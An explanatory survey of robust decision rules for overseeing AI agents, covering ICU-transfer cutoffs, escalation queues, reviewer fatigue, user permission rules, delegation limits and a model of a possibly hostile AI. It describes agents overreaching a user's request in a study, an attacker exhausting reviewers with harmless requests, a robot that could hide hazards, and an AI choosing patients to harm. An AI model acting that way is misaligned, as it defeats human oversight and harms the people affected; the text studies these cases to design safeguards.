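As with medical treatment, doubt about the effects of stepping in can favour waiting. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a machine's owner can scrap it for a fixed sum or rebuild it, but doesn't know exactly how fast a rebuilt machine will wear. With a larger ambiguity set, the owner scraps the machine sooner but, under a further assumption about how it wears, rebuilds it later. In the example, the overseer also steps in later if a takeover might be worth as little as 45. Waiting in the shaky state is then worth 40 + 0.3 × 45 = 53.5 in the worst case, more than taking over, so the overseer goes back to waiting until the condition is bad.

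### Transfers to intensive care

Hospitals face a similar decision about patients on ordinary wards. Patients who crash and need an emergency transfer to intensive care die more often than those who go there directly, but intensive care beds are scarce. *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2020) examines when doctors should move a patient before a crash.

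The model follows a single patient, who has a severity score from 1 to 10. Every six hours the doctor either transfers the patient or waits. A patient who stays may move to any other score, crash, recover and go home, or die. A transfer ends the process with a fixed payoff, which is higher than the payoff for a crash and lower than the payoff for recovering on the ward. The difference between the transfer and recovery payoffs accounts for the use of a bed.

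The best policy for known probabilities is a cutoff under three assumptions. The first is only that a quick recovery is worth more than staying on the ward forever. The second is that the expected payoff from crashing, recovering or dying in the next six hours doesn't rise with severity. The third concerns S(i), the probability that a patient with score i is still on the ward six hours later:

S(i + 1) / S(i) ≤ (r_ward + β r_transfer) / (r_ward + β r_recovery).

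Together these make waiting less attractive for sicker patients. Without them, a cutoff can be wrong. Grand-Clément and colleagues construct a case with two scores in which sicker patients have better prospects if they stay on the ward, so the best policy is to transfer the less sick patients and leave the sicker ones where they are.

The third assumption is demanding, although Grand-Clément and colleagues call the assumptions mild and report that their data satisfy them. With the payoffs they use, its right-hand side is about 0.76, so the chance of remaining on the ward has to fall by almost a quarter with each step in severity, and to less than a tenth of its initial value over all nine steps. A cutoff may still be best where the assumptions fail, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

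The doctor can only estimate the transition probabilities, and the errors are probably related across scores, since age or past illness can affect patients at every score. Grand-Clément and colleagues therefore treat the probabilities for each score as a fixed mixture of eight shared patterns and let the patterns vary, so an error in one pattern affects several scores at once. They also assume that every set of probabilities in the ambiguity set satisfies the conditions above.

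The proof that the robust policy is a cutoff then relies on a saddle point. The worst-case probabilities at that point belong to the ambiguity set, so they satisfy the conditions, and the best policy for them is a cutoff. A second argument compares the robust policy with the policy for the estimated probabilities. If the policy for the estimates transfers patients with a certain score, transfer is worth more than waiting under those estimates. Waiting is worth even less in the worst case, while the value of transfer is the same, so the robust policy transfers these patients too. The theorem states that the robust cutoff is strictly lower, but the proof shows only that it is no higher.

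The data came from 296,381 hospitalisations at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California, of which 174,632 remained after exclusions. In the single-patient model, the best cutoff was a score of 6 with the estimated probabilities and 5 with each of the three ambiguity sets tried. Lowering the cutoff from 6 to 5 raises the share of patients transferred from 10.2 to 27.1 per cent.

Grand-Clément and colleagues then simulated a whole hospital. When they drew 20 sets of probabilities at random from the 95 per cent confidence intervals, mortality differed from the original estimate by 3.8 per cent on average and 8.8 per cent at most. With the worst-case probabilities, it rose by 18 to 23 per cent in the narrowest ambiguity set and by 40 to 50 per cent in the other two. A planner who tests a policy only with random errors can therefore miss most of the possible rise in mortality. Some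 of the worst cases, however, go slightly beyond the data. Even in the narrowest set, the worst case for the cutoff of 5 had 5 of the 130 probabilities outside their confidence intervals.

In another case from the hospital simulation, planning for the worst case led to fewer transfers instead of more. Suppose the planner wants the lowest mortality possible without average intensive care occupancy exceeding 72 per cent. Using the estimated probabilities, the planner chooses a cutoff of 5, but occupancy could then reach 74.0 per cent in the worst case. A planner who wants to stay within the limit even then chooses 6 and transfers fewer patients. The result differs from the earlier one because this planner is guarding against a shortage of beds rather than harm to a patient.

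### When a robust policy has to randomise

These results depend on the shape of the ambiguity set as well as on steady deterioration. A set is *rectangular* if the worst case for one state and action does not restrict the worst case for any other. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), there is always an optimal policy for a rectangular set that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. For general sets, every optimal policy may have to randomise and depend on the past. The eight-pattern set in the intensive-care study is not rectangular in this sense, but an earlier theorem guarantees a deterministic optimal policy for sets of its kind.

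Randomising helps when errors about different actions are linked. Suppose a system has failed, and either a restart or a rollback will fix it, but the overseer doesn't know which. The fix is worth 100. Either action alone is worth 0 in the worst case, but tossing a coin to choose between them is worth 50 on average, whichever is right. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a similar example, where every deterministic policy has a worst-case payoff of 0 and choosing uniformly at random does better. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) shows that when the overseer cares about the long-run average payoff, linked errors can mean that no optimal policy exists.

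### Escalation to a busy reviewer

When an AI system passes risky decisions to people, the overseer's capacity matters as much as it does in the hospital. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a stream of tasks, each with a risk score s. The AI either handles a task or sends it to a queue for human review. The AI's reliability θ switches at random between better and worse regimes, and in a worse regime the same score means a higher expected loss from error.

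If q tasks are already waiting or under review, one more costs a fee c plus the delay it causes to the tasks behind it. The best rule is to escalate when

cost of error(s, θ) ≥ c + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ),

where V is now the expected future cost, so the difference on the right is the price of a place in the queue. The cost of error rises with s, which makes the rule a cutoff for any given q and θ, but the cutoff changes with both. A longer queue makes a place dearer and raises the cutoff.

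In Wang and Rachev's simulation, the fee is 2 and an error costs 50s² on average when the AI is reliable and 100s² when it isn't. If a place in the queue is free, the cutoff is 0.2 when the AI is reliable and 0.14 when it isn't. If a place costs 6 in both cases, the cutoffs are 0.4 and 0.28. Lower reliability therefore usually means more review. But lower reliability also means that more tasks will need review soon, which raises the cost of a place. If that cost rose from 6 to more than 14 when reliability fell, the cutoff would rise. Wang and Rachev rule this out by assuming that the extra cost of errors always outweighs the extra cost of a place.

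No cutoff can make up for a shortage of reviewers, either. Suppose a safety standard forbids the AI from handling tasks above a certain risk. If those tasks arrive faster on average than people can review them, the overseer must either break the standard or let the queue grow indefinitely.

In the simulation, ten tasks arrived per minute and five reviewers could each handle 1.2. The best adaptive cutoff had an average cost of 26.05, compared with 27.00 for a cutoff that responded only to the queue and 58.37 for a fixed cutoff. Most of this gap probably comes from a badly chosen fixed cutoff, which left the reviewers almost idle, with an average of 0.22 tasks waiting or under review. With the same parameters, the standard formula for a queue with five servers gives a cost of about 23 per minute for a fixed cutoff of 0.3. That is lower than the 26.05 for the supposedly optimal rule, so the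 simulated savings are not reliable. The theorem still shows that a fixed cutoff is not optimal, but it doesn't show that a well-chosen one does much worse. Grand-Clément and colleagues cite earlier hospital simulations in which cutoffs that varied with the number of free beds did about as well as fixed ones.

Wang and Rachev don't use worst-case reasoning. Their overseer always knows which regime the AI is in and how likely that regime is to change. An overseer who has to infer the regime from an alarm will adjust the cutoff late.

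### Reviewers who tire or say yes

Wang and Rachev also assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops this assumption. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and had a language model score their risk. Actions above a cutoff went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first C reviews, after which its reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20 per cent.

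| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through | The same if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is never safest in these simulations, and an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by sending many harmless requests first. But the results come from modelling, as Turan states, without human reviewers. The modelled reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, so the best share of actions to escalate depends on how many arrive before a rest. A study of real reviewers would have to establish whether people tire as the model assumes.

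Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analyzed data from 113 people without a professional software background who supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let 8 actions through and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 that overreached. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

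| | Approve each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people who set their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between people who set their own rules and model review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of requests but did not reliably save time once setup time was included.

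The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule only triggers a request for approval, whereas a "never" rule blocks the action. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead when they were asked about them. For private data, "never" would have blocked overreaching actions without blocking any useful ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

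The experiment has weaknesses. Yan assigned participants randomly at first, but later placed all new ones in the group with rules. Among the 94 participants from the randomised stage, the gap between setting rules and approving each action was 25.0 points, although only 16 of them had set rules. No real money or data was at stake, and the categories may have been too broad to forbid outright. Some approvals that counted as overreach may also have been sensible. For example, 88 per cent of the first group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do.

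Even so, the results are evidence against both models' assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect. The first group saw only 18 requests and still approved 40 per cent of the overreach. The results also show that fewer requests do not guarantee more careful answers.

### Two cutoffs at once

Sometimes the AI has information about a danger that its overseer lacks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is failing, which the human operator can't see. Only the operator knows how much an accident would matter compared with a delay. The robot can go ahead or ask first, which carries a penalty of 100, and the operator can then approve the action or stop it.

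For an operator who cares about accidents, the retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The robot puts the probability that it is dealing with such an operator at b = 0.5, and the operator puts the probability of a hazard at q = 0.3. If the operator does not treat a request as evidence of danger, the robot should ask only when it knows of a hazard and

b > 100/840 ≈ 0.12 and q > 430/(430 + 840) ≈ 0.34.

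b must be above the first cutoff for asking to be worthwhile, and q must be above the second for the operator to stop the action. Here q is below the second cutoff, since the operator expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from the retrieval and would approve it. Asking would not change the outcome, so the robot goes ahead and the shelf collapses. No cutoff on b or q alone reproduces this rule, because a high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other.

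If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the second cutoff disappears. The operator can then infer from a request that the shelf is unsafe, whatever they believed before, and the expected gain over never asking is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. Over repeated interactions, the operator may also learn to distrust such retrievals after seeing accidents or requests they ignored at first. But in Tong's model the robot and the operator have the same payoffs. A robot with different goals could stay silent about the bracket or ask when nothing was wrong, and the operator could no longer take a request as evidence of danger.

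## Why give an untrusted agent a simple limit instead of a detailed rule?

An operator who can't trust the warehouse robot's reports can still decide what the robot is allowed to do. Bengt Holmström posed the general problem in the late 1970s, in *On The Theory of Delegation*: an agent knows more than the principal and wants something different, and the principal cannot pay the agent to behave.

In the standard version, the situation is described by a number θ between 0 and 1, called the state, which only the agent observes. The principal wants the action a to equal θ and loses (a − θ)². The agent wants it to equal θ + b and loses (a − θ − b)², where b is the agent's bias. For example, b is positive for a manager who always wants to invest more than headquarters does.

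If the principal writes a detailed rule that names an action for every state, the agent will report whichever state leads to the action it likes best, since only the agent sees the state. The rule therefore lets the agent choose any action that appears in it. For this reason, *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) treats the principal's problem as choosing a *delegation set*, the set of actions the agent may choose from. An interval such as "anything up to 0.9" is a limit, while a set with gaps, such as "up to 0.3, or between 0.6 and 0.9", is a more detailed rule.

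### Known preferences

According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024), Holmström proved that letting the agent choose from an interval is optimal if all states are equally likely, losses are quadratic and the bias is constant. For a bias b between 0 and 1/2, the best upper limit is 1 − b. With b = 0.1, the agent takes its favourite action in states up to 0.8 and takes 0.9 in all higher states, which is what the principal wants on average in those states. The mean squared error is 0.0087, compared with 0.0100 if the agent is free to choose any action and 0.0833 if the principal always takes 0.5. Most of the benefit therefore comes from delegating at all, and the limit adds a little.

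A gap would hurt the principal here. Suppose the principal also bans everything between 0.45 and 0.55. An agent that wanted slightly less than 0.5 would then choose 0.45, which is closer to what the principal wants, but an agent that wanted slightly more than 0.5 would choose 0.55, which is further away. Squaring gives the larger errors more weight, so the mean squared error in the affected states rises from 0.0100 to 0.0108.

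The gap could pay off only if the states in which the agent drops were much more common than those in which it jumps. Ball and Gao give the condition that rules this out for a constant bias. If f is the density of the states, an interval is optimal when

f′(θ)/f(θ) > −1/b for every θ.

With a bias of b = 0.1, the density may fall by a factor of up to 2.7 over each distance of 0.1. If the bias is smaller, the density may fall faster.

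Gaps in the permitted set help when the agent responds too little to the state. Suppose the principal still wants θ but a cautious agent wants 0.4 + 0.2θ, which is never below 0.4 or above 0.6. If the agent chooses freely, the mean squared error is 0.053. If the principal permits only 0.25 and 0.75, the agent takes 0.25 in states below 0.5 and 0.75 in states above it, and the error falls to 0.021. For equally likely states, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano found that an interval is optimal if the bias varies little with the state, and a set of two actions is optimal if it varies enough. Alonso and Matouschek later characterised the best set for any bias under quadratic losses, and showed that it is an interval when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

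A gap in the permitted actions can also make an agent gather more information. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent has to work to learn the state. If the principal bans the actions around the one an uninformed agent would choose, staying uninformed becomes less attractive and the agent investigates more. For an agent with a small bias, the best set of permitted actions has both such a gap and a cap.

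### Unknown second choices

In the example with two permitted actions, 0.25 and 0.75, the principal relied on the cautious agent to take the one nearer its favourite. In state 0.2 the agent's favourite is 0.44, so it should take 0.25. But an agent that dislikes falling short more than overshooting might take 0.75. If the agent took the wrong action in every state, the mean squared error would be 0.27, more than three times what it would be if the principal ignored the agent.

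*Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2025) studies a principal with this problem. The principal knows how likely each state is and which action the agent likes best in each. Beyond that, the principal knows only that the agent's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the agent likes actions less the further they are from its favourite in a given direction. The ambiguity set contains every preference of this kind, and the principal wants the maximin delegation set.

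When actions are numbers, the best delegation set is always an interval. You can see why by taking any set with a gap and filling the gap in.

- If the agent's favourite action was already permitted, the agent takes it before and after the change.
- If the favourite is beyond either end of the set, the agent takes the nearest end before and after.
- If the favourite is in the gap, the agent used to take one of the gap's two edges, and the principal could not tell which. Now it takes its favourite, which is between them.

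If the principal's preferences are also single-peaked, an action between the two edges is at least as good for the principal as the worse edge, so the guarantee never falls.

For example, suppose that the agent wants 0.5, the principal wants 0.4, and the principal has banned everything between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent may take 0.4, for an error of 0, but it may also take 0.6, for an error of 0.2. If the principal lifts the ban, the agent takes 0.5 and the error is 0.1. The ban helps only if the agent chooses 0.4 over 0.6, so a principal who wants a guarantee shouldn't impose it.

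The principal can fill gaps without moving the outer ends of the set. Alonso and colleagues find that the best interval is the one Holmström's principal would choose, so the limit of 0.9 in the first example is also the robust one. Under an interval, the agent's choice depends only on its favourite action, so doubts about its other preferences don't change the principal's guarantee, whereas they can only lower the guarantee of a set with gaps. An interval that is optimal for one ambiguity set therefore stays optimal for any larger ambiguity set that keeps preferences single-peaked.

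Alonso and colleagues summarise their argument as "Sophisticated rules leave more space for manipulation". A gap in the permitted range has two edges, and an agent whose preferred action falls inside the gap can choose either one. A cap has one edge, so every agent it stops ends up there. The argument concerns agents that obey the rule, so it differs from the worry that complicated rules are hard to enforce. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* reaches a similar conclusion for a principal who doesn't know the size of the agent's bias and could offer a choice of terms. If the principal's utility is concave enough, meaning that large errors are disproportionately bad, the best contract is the same cap for every agent.

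The argument fails if the principal's preferences have two peaks. A half-finished database migration, for instance, may be worse than either leaving the old database alone or moving everything. An operator who knows this should forbid stopping halfway, even without knowing which of the two the agent will choose.

It also matters that the principal is unsure of the agent's preferences. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who knows those preferences exactly but doesn't know which states are likely. If the principal must announce a fixed set of allowed actions, it is optimal to give the agent complete freedom when its bias is at most 1/2, and to allow only the action 1/2 when its bias is larger. A principal who can randomise does better by allowing a default action, forbidding a range just above it, and usually allowing an interval with random ends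 beyond that gap. The gap is safe in this model because the principal can predict which edge the agent will choose. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) reports that Alonso and colleagues' result still holds when the principal knows neither the agent's second choices nor how likely the states are.

### Limits on several things at once

Most agents choose more than one thing, such as how much to spend and what to spend it on. For such agents, the counterpart of an interval is a *convex* set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. Alonso and colleagues prove that adding the points needed to make a delegation set convex never lowers the guarantee.

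In the proof, a permitted action is visible from an agent's favourite, x, if no other permitted action lies on the straight line between the two. The agent will never take an action that isn't visible, because its single-peaked preferences make the closer action on that line better. Apart from some borderline cases, an agent could choose any visible action, depending on its preferences. When the principal fills in the permitted set, every action that is visible afterwards is a mixture of actions that were visible before. For a principal with single-peaked preferences, a mixture is never worse than the worst action in it.

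A more complicated set can sometimes tie with a convex one, but a second theorem shows that every optimal set is convex under three further conditions: the agent's possible favourite actions form a convex set, none of them is too rare, and the principal's preferences are strictly single-peaked. Without the first condition, a non-convex set can do equally well. For example, if a perfectly aligned agent only ever wants 0 or 1, permitting just those two actions works as well as permitting everything from 0 to 1.

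#### From no discretion to full discretion

When actions have several dimensions, a limit that looks sensible can backfire. Suppose an action is a point on a disk of radius 1. The agent wants the point θ, and the principal wants λθ, with λ between 0 and 1. They agree on the direction but not on the distance from the center, as when a firm likes a manager's mix of investments but wants less of each. All directions are equally likely.

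If the agent always takes the permitted action nearest its favourite, the principal should permit a smaller disk. Its radius is λ/(2 − λ) if losses are quadratic and all distances from the centre are equally likely. The radius rises from 0.25 at λ = 0.4 to 0.43 at λ = 0.6, so an agent that agrees more with the principal gets more freedom.

If the principal doesn't know the agent's second choices, the best rule is to permit only the centre when λ is below 1/2 and to permit everything when λ is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, all disks around the centre are equally good.

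Some geometry explains the jump. Suppose the permitted disk has radius r and the agent's favourite is at distance s from the centre. If s is greater than r, the agent can't have its favourite, and the visible actions form the arc of the smaller disk that faces it. The worst of these for the principal are at the ends of the arc, well off to the side. If s is at most r, the agent simply takes its favourite. In both cases, the worst squared error is

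λ²s² + (1 − 2λ) × m², where m is the smaller of r and s.

The first term is the squared error of staying at the centre, so the second is the effect of giving the agent freedom. The second term is negative when λ is above 1/2, so a larger disk is always better, and positive when λ is below 1/2, so any freedom increases the error.

For example, if λ = 0.6 and the favourite is on the rim of the large disk, the principal wants an action at distance 0.6. With a limit of 0.43, an agent that takes the nearest allowed action makes an error of 0.17. But an agent that changes direction can make an error of 0.57, more than the 0.40 it would make without a limit. Alonso and colleagues explain that a limit on distance alone provokes unpredictable changes of direction.

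Not knowing an agent's preferences can therefore be a reason to give it more freedom. The agent with λ = 0.6 may go all the way to the rim, although the principal never wants to go beyond 0.6. The abstract of the 2026 version of *Robust Delegation* also states a version of the "ally principle", that an agent that agrees with the principal on enough dimensions should be unconstrained on all of them. The 2025 version gives a numerical condition for one such case, where the agent chooses many numbers between 0 and 1. With squared errors and all states equally likely, complete freedom is the only optimal rule if there are more than 12 dimensions of agreement for every dimension of conflict. Restricting the agent on the few disputed dimensions could lead it to distort its choices on the many where it would otherwise do what the principal wants.

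#### Why a single linear quota fails

A linear quota, such as a ceiling on total spending or on one kind of action, is a common way to restrict several things at once. Suppose the principal permits every point on the disk whose first coordinate is at most 0.5. The quota then creates a straight edge from (0.5, −0.87) to (0.5, 0.87). If the agent's favourite is (0.8, 0), a straight line from it can reach any point on that edge without crossing another permitted point, so the agent might choose any of them. A quota meant to move the first coordinate by 0.3 could therefore move the second by as much as 0.87.

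This agent would never choose the far ends of a boundary that bulged outwards. Alonso and colleagues prove that, in two dimensions, if the boundary of the set of possible favourites has no straight stretches, neither does the boundary of any optimal set. This again requires that no favourite is too rare and that the principal's payoff is strictly concave. Under these conditions, a single linear quota is never optimal. The best limit is still simple in that it has no gaps, but it trades the dimensions off against each other along a curve, which is harder to write into a rule than a single number.

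Paying the agent to choose well doesn't solve the problem either, because the ambiguity set includes an agent that cares about almost nothing except the money. That agent would take whichever action pays most, whatever the state, and the principal would do better not to delegate.

### Rankings, quotas and budgets

Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, also looks for maximin rules, but for a principal who delegates many similar decisions and does not know the agent's favourite actions. His example is a school that has a teacher grade a class. The teacher may be strict, lenient, or inclined to give everyone a B. The school knows only that the teacher, like the school itself, wants better students to get better grades. Formally, for any actions a₂ > a₁ and states θ₂ > θ₁,

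U(a₂, θ₂) − U(a₁, θ₂) ≥ U(a₂, θ₁) − U(a₁, θ₁),

so a higher action is worth more in a higher state. Each party's total payoff is the sum over all the decisions.

The maximin rule is a strict grading curve. The school fixes the list of grades in advance, and the teacher only ranks the students. Every possible teacher ranks them honestly, because if a weaker student had the better of two grades, swapping the grades could only raise the teacher's payoff, by the inequality above, and the school's too. All teachers therefore act as if they shared the school's aims, which Frankel calls aligned delegation.

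Giving the teacher more flexibility would not improve the guarantee. The ambiguity set contains extreme teachers who care first about the average grade, then about the spread of the grades, and so on, and who consider the students' work only when all of that is settled. Such a teacher would use any freedom over the list of grades in the same way for a brilliant class as for a weak one, so the school may as well fix the list itself.

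The school loses little if there are many students. Suppose each student's ideal grade is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, and losses are quadratic. With N students, the best list gives a grade of j/(N + 1) to the student ranked j-th from the bottom. The school then gets a share (N − 1)/(N + 1) of what it would gain from seeing the students' work itself. This share is zero for one student, a third for two and 80 per cent for nine.

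When decisions come one at a time, the agent cannot rank cases it hasn't seen yet. The maximin rule is then a quota, which gives the agent a fixed list of actions to cross off, one per decision. The proof requires quadratic losses. If the principal also knows that the agent's bias is the same for every decision, but not how large it is, a budget is better. It lets the agent choose any actions that add up to a fixed total, such as any set of grades that averages 3.0.

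These rules differ from Alonso and colleagues' results because the two principals know different things about the agent. A fixed list of grades is not a convex set, and Alonso and colleagues prove that a rule such as an exact budget, which removes a whole dimension of choice, is worse for their principal than not delegating. Their principal knows what the agent wants but not how it trades one decision off against another. Frankel's principal doesn't know what the agent wants but does know something about those trade-offs. A quota on an AI agent's actions is therefore robust only if the overseer knows enough about how the agent makes them. McGovern and colleagues show that, under certain symmetry conditions, linking decisions gains nothing if the principal knows the agent's preferences but not how the states are distributed or related, so it is optimal to treat each decision separately.

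### An AI that may be hostile

A teacher who wanted to reward the worst students would reverse Frankel's ranking. Frankel assumes there are no such teachers, but an overseer may not be able to rule out an AI with the equivalent aim. Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2026) studies a designer who does not know whether an AI shares the designer's goal or has exactly the opposite one.

The main example is a risky medical treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows what share p of each group of patients the treatment would help, but not which patients. The AI sees more data, such as laboratory results, that may reveal which patients would benefit. The designer can fix the share of each group that gets the treatment and let the AI choose the patients. The data are perfectly informative in both the best and worst cases,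 but the AI is aligned in the best case and hostile in the worst.

Suppose a treatment has success rates of 0.4 and 0.6 in two groups of 100 patients, so it would help 40 patients in the first group and 60 in the second, and harm the rest. Each patient helped adds 1 to the payoff, and each patient harmed subtracts 1. A designer who distrusts the AI treats nobody in the first group, for a payoff of 0, and everybody in the second, for 60 − 40 = 20. A designer who relies on the AI tells it to treat exactly 40 patients in the first group and 60 in the second. An aligned AI picks the patients whom the treatment helps, for payoffs of 40 and 60. In the first group, a hostile AI picks 40 patients whom the treatment harms, for a payoff of −40. The second group has only 40 such patients, so the AI also has to treat 20 whom the treatment helps, and the payoff is 20 − 40 = −20.

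| Success rate | Distrust | Reliance, best case | Reliance, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 60 | −20 |
| Both groups | 20 | 100 | −60 |

In each group, relying on the AI adds 40 in the best case and subtracts 40 in the worst. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this one-to-one ratio holds for any groups if nothing restricts what the data can reveal. No compromise, such as relying on the AI for only some groups, improves the ratio. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore ignore the AI, and one who gives it less than half should rely on the AI everywhere. The ratio depends on the payoffs, however. If a harm counted ten times as much as a success, relying on the AI in the first group would risk 400 to gain 40.

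The fixed treatment rate is a simple limit that improves the worst case. Without it, a hostile AI could treat all 60 patients in the first group whom the treatment harms, which would lower the worst case from −40 to −60. In the second group, the worst case would fall from −20 to −40. The limit doesn't change the best case, because an aligned AI would treat the required number in each group anyway. The limit has to be an exact quota, because under a cap of 60 in the second group, a hostile AI would treat only the 40 patients whom the treatment harms.

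#### Limits on information

The designer can improve on the one-for-one trade by choosing which data the AI sees. Suppose that in the first group, the designer withholds any data that would identify patients with a success probability below 0.2, but lets the AI see the data that identify certain successes. The designer then lets the AI treat 25 patients. An aligned AI can still find 25 whom the treatment is certain to help, for a payoff of 25. At worst, a hostile AI picks 25 patients with a success probability of 0.2, of whom the treatment helps 5 and harms 20, for a payoff of −15. By relying on the AI, the designer now risks losing 15 to gain at most 25.

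The best restriction limits either evidence of success or evidence of harm, but not both. If the treatment is unlikely to help a group, the default is to treat nobody, and an aligned AI is useful because it finds the exceptions who would benefit. The designer should therefore never limit how strongly the data can point to success, but may withhold data that point to certain harm, which are more useful to a hostile AI. If the treatment is likely to help a group, the default is to treat everybody, and an aligned AI is useful because it finds the patients to leave out. The designer then leaves evidence of harm unrestricted but may limit evidence of success, which a hostile AI could use to deny treatment to the patients who would gain most.

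How much to withhold depends on the weight η that the designer gives the worst case. For a group with p up to 1/2, the lowest success probability that the data should be able to reveal is

1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)),

or 0 if this is negative. Once it reaches p, the data tell the AI nothing and the designer is back to distrust. In the group with p = 0.4, a designer with η = 0.6 would refuse to use an AI with unrestricted data. With the probability kept above 0.29, the designer should let the AI treat about 15 patients out of 100, which gains 15 in the best case and loses 6 in the worst.

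The formula also determines which groups the designer hands over first. As the restriction tightens, the possible loss for each unit of possible gain falls towards |1 − 2p|, which is close to zero when a group's success rate p is near one half. Even a very cautious designer will therefore hand those groups over. Fudenberg and Liang illustrate this with three age groups in a hospital, using their formulas to find the highest weight on the worst case at which the hospital should still rely on the AI.

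| Age group | Success rate | Rely on the AI if η is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 40–75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The hospital first trusts the AI in the groups where the hospital's own knowledge is least useful. It follows a threshold rule that scores each group by how far its success rate is from one half. A pure maximin designer (η = 1) does not rely on the AI in any of these groups.

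The restriction on data is harder to apply than the treatment rate. A hospital can count treatments, but to restrict the data it has to know how much each laboratory result can reveal about success, and the model assumes the hospital doesn't know how the data relate to success. Fudenberg and Liang treat these bounds as abstract choices and leave deriving them from actual data to future work. In their model, the AI is either completely aligned or completely hostile, and the designer decides only once, whereas a real overseer could adjust the limits as evidence came in.

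### When an agent needs no limits

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines how closely an AI's values and beliefs must match the principal's before the principal should let it decide everything. The paper assumes that both parties maximise expected utility and that the principal is unsure what the AI believes and wants. Under some technical conditions, the principal should delegate every possible decision only if, for any two acts a and b, the AI prefers a to b whenever the principal would prefer a to b after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants.

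This condition comes close to requiring perfect alignment. A single disagreement breaks it, even with better information, because the possible decisions include one where that disagreement leaves the principal worse off.

A principal who delegates only some decisions can accept much more disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, the principal thinks rain has a probability of 0.5 and will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price not yet known. The AI puts the probability at 0.6 whenever it is going to rain and at 0.4 whenever it isn't. The AI is far too unsure of itself. At a price of 0.9 it would turn down even a winning ticket, but so would the principal. At prices between 0.4 and 0.6 the AI buys only winning tickets, and at all other prices it does what the principal would have done. So the principal should let it decide about this bet at any price. This holds even though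 a principal who knew the AI's probability could tell whether it was going to rain, and would then disagree with the AI at some prices.

The disk example is just as lenient for the same reason. An agent with λ = 0.6 wants to go two thirds further than the principal and still gets complete freedom, but only over one kind of decision whose range the principal knows in advance. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a more capable AI may not stay within such a range, because it has options people lack and can get into situations they would never face, such as automated negotiations with very high stakes. Even a principal who would trust the AI with any given decision may have reason not to delegate if the AI would face worse decisions than a person would.

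## Why would a regulator set a hard limit on a technology it does not understand?

A principal who delegates a fixed range of decisions can set the limit once. With a new technology, nobody knows at the start whether it is safe. The firm and the regulator both learn more as the firm develops it, and the firm usually learns more than the regulator. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024, revised November 2025) look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome in this situation. The rule they find is an *adaptive sandbox*, which lets the firm develop the technology freely up to a limit, without taxes or subsidies, and permits nothing beyond it. The regulator moves the limit only in response to its own evidence.

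### Development that cannot be undone

In the model, the level l measures how far the firm has taken its research or deployment. The firm can raise the level but never lower it. A higher level is better for society if the technology is safe and worse if it is dangerous. The firm and the regulator start with the same probability that it is safe. As the level rises, the firm sees all the evidence that the regulator sees and possibly more. The regulator doesn't know what the extra evidence is. It could be a separate series of tests, or the same results a little sooner.

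The firm is also less risk-averse than the regulator. If v is the regulator's payoff and u the firm's, then

u = g(v), where g is increasing and convex,

so the firm gives losses less weight relative to gains. This can happen because other people bear part of the harm, or because the firm is in a race with rivals.

The regulator can choose any path of taxes and subsidies that depends on its evidence so far. An infinite tax amounts to a ban, so the possible rules include limits, quotas and mixtures of limits and taxes. Tax revenue doesn't count in the regulator's payoff. The ambiguity set contains every way the firm might learn and every g of the kind described.

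For example, suppose the level can be anything from 0 to 1. At level l the regulator gains l if the technology is safe and loses 3l² if it is dangerous, and the firm counts only a third of the loss. If the technology is safe with probability p, the expected payoffs are

regulator: pl − 3(1 − p)l², which is highest at l = p/(6(1 − p));

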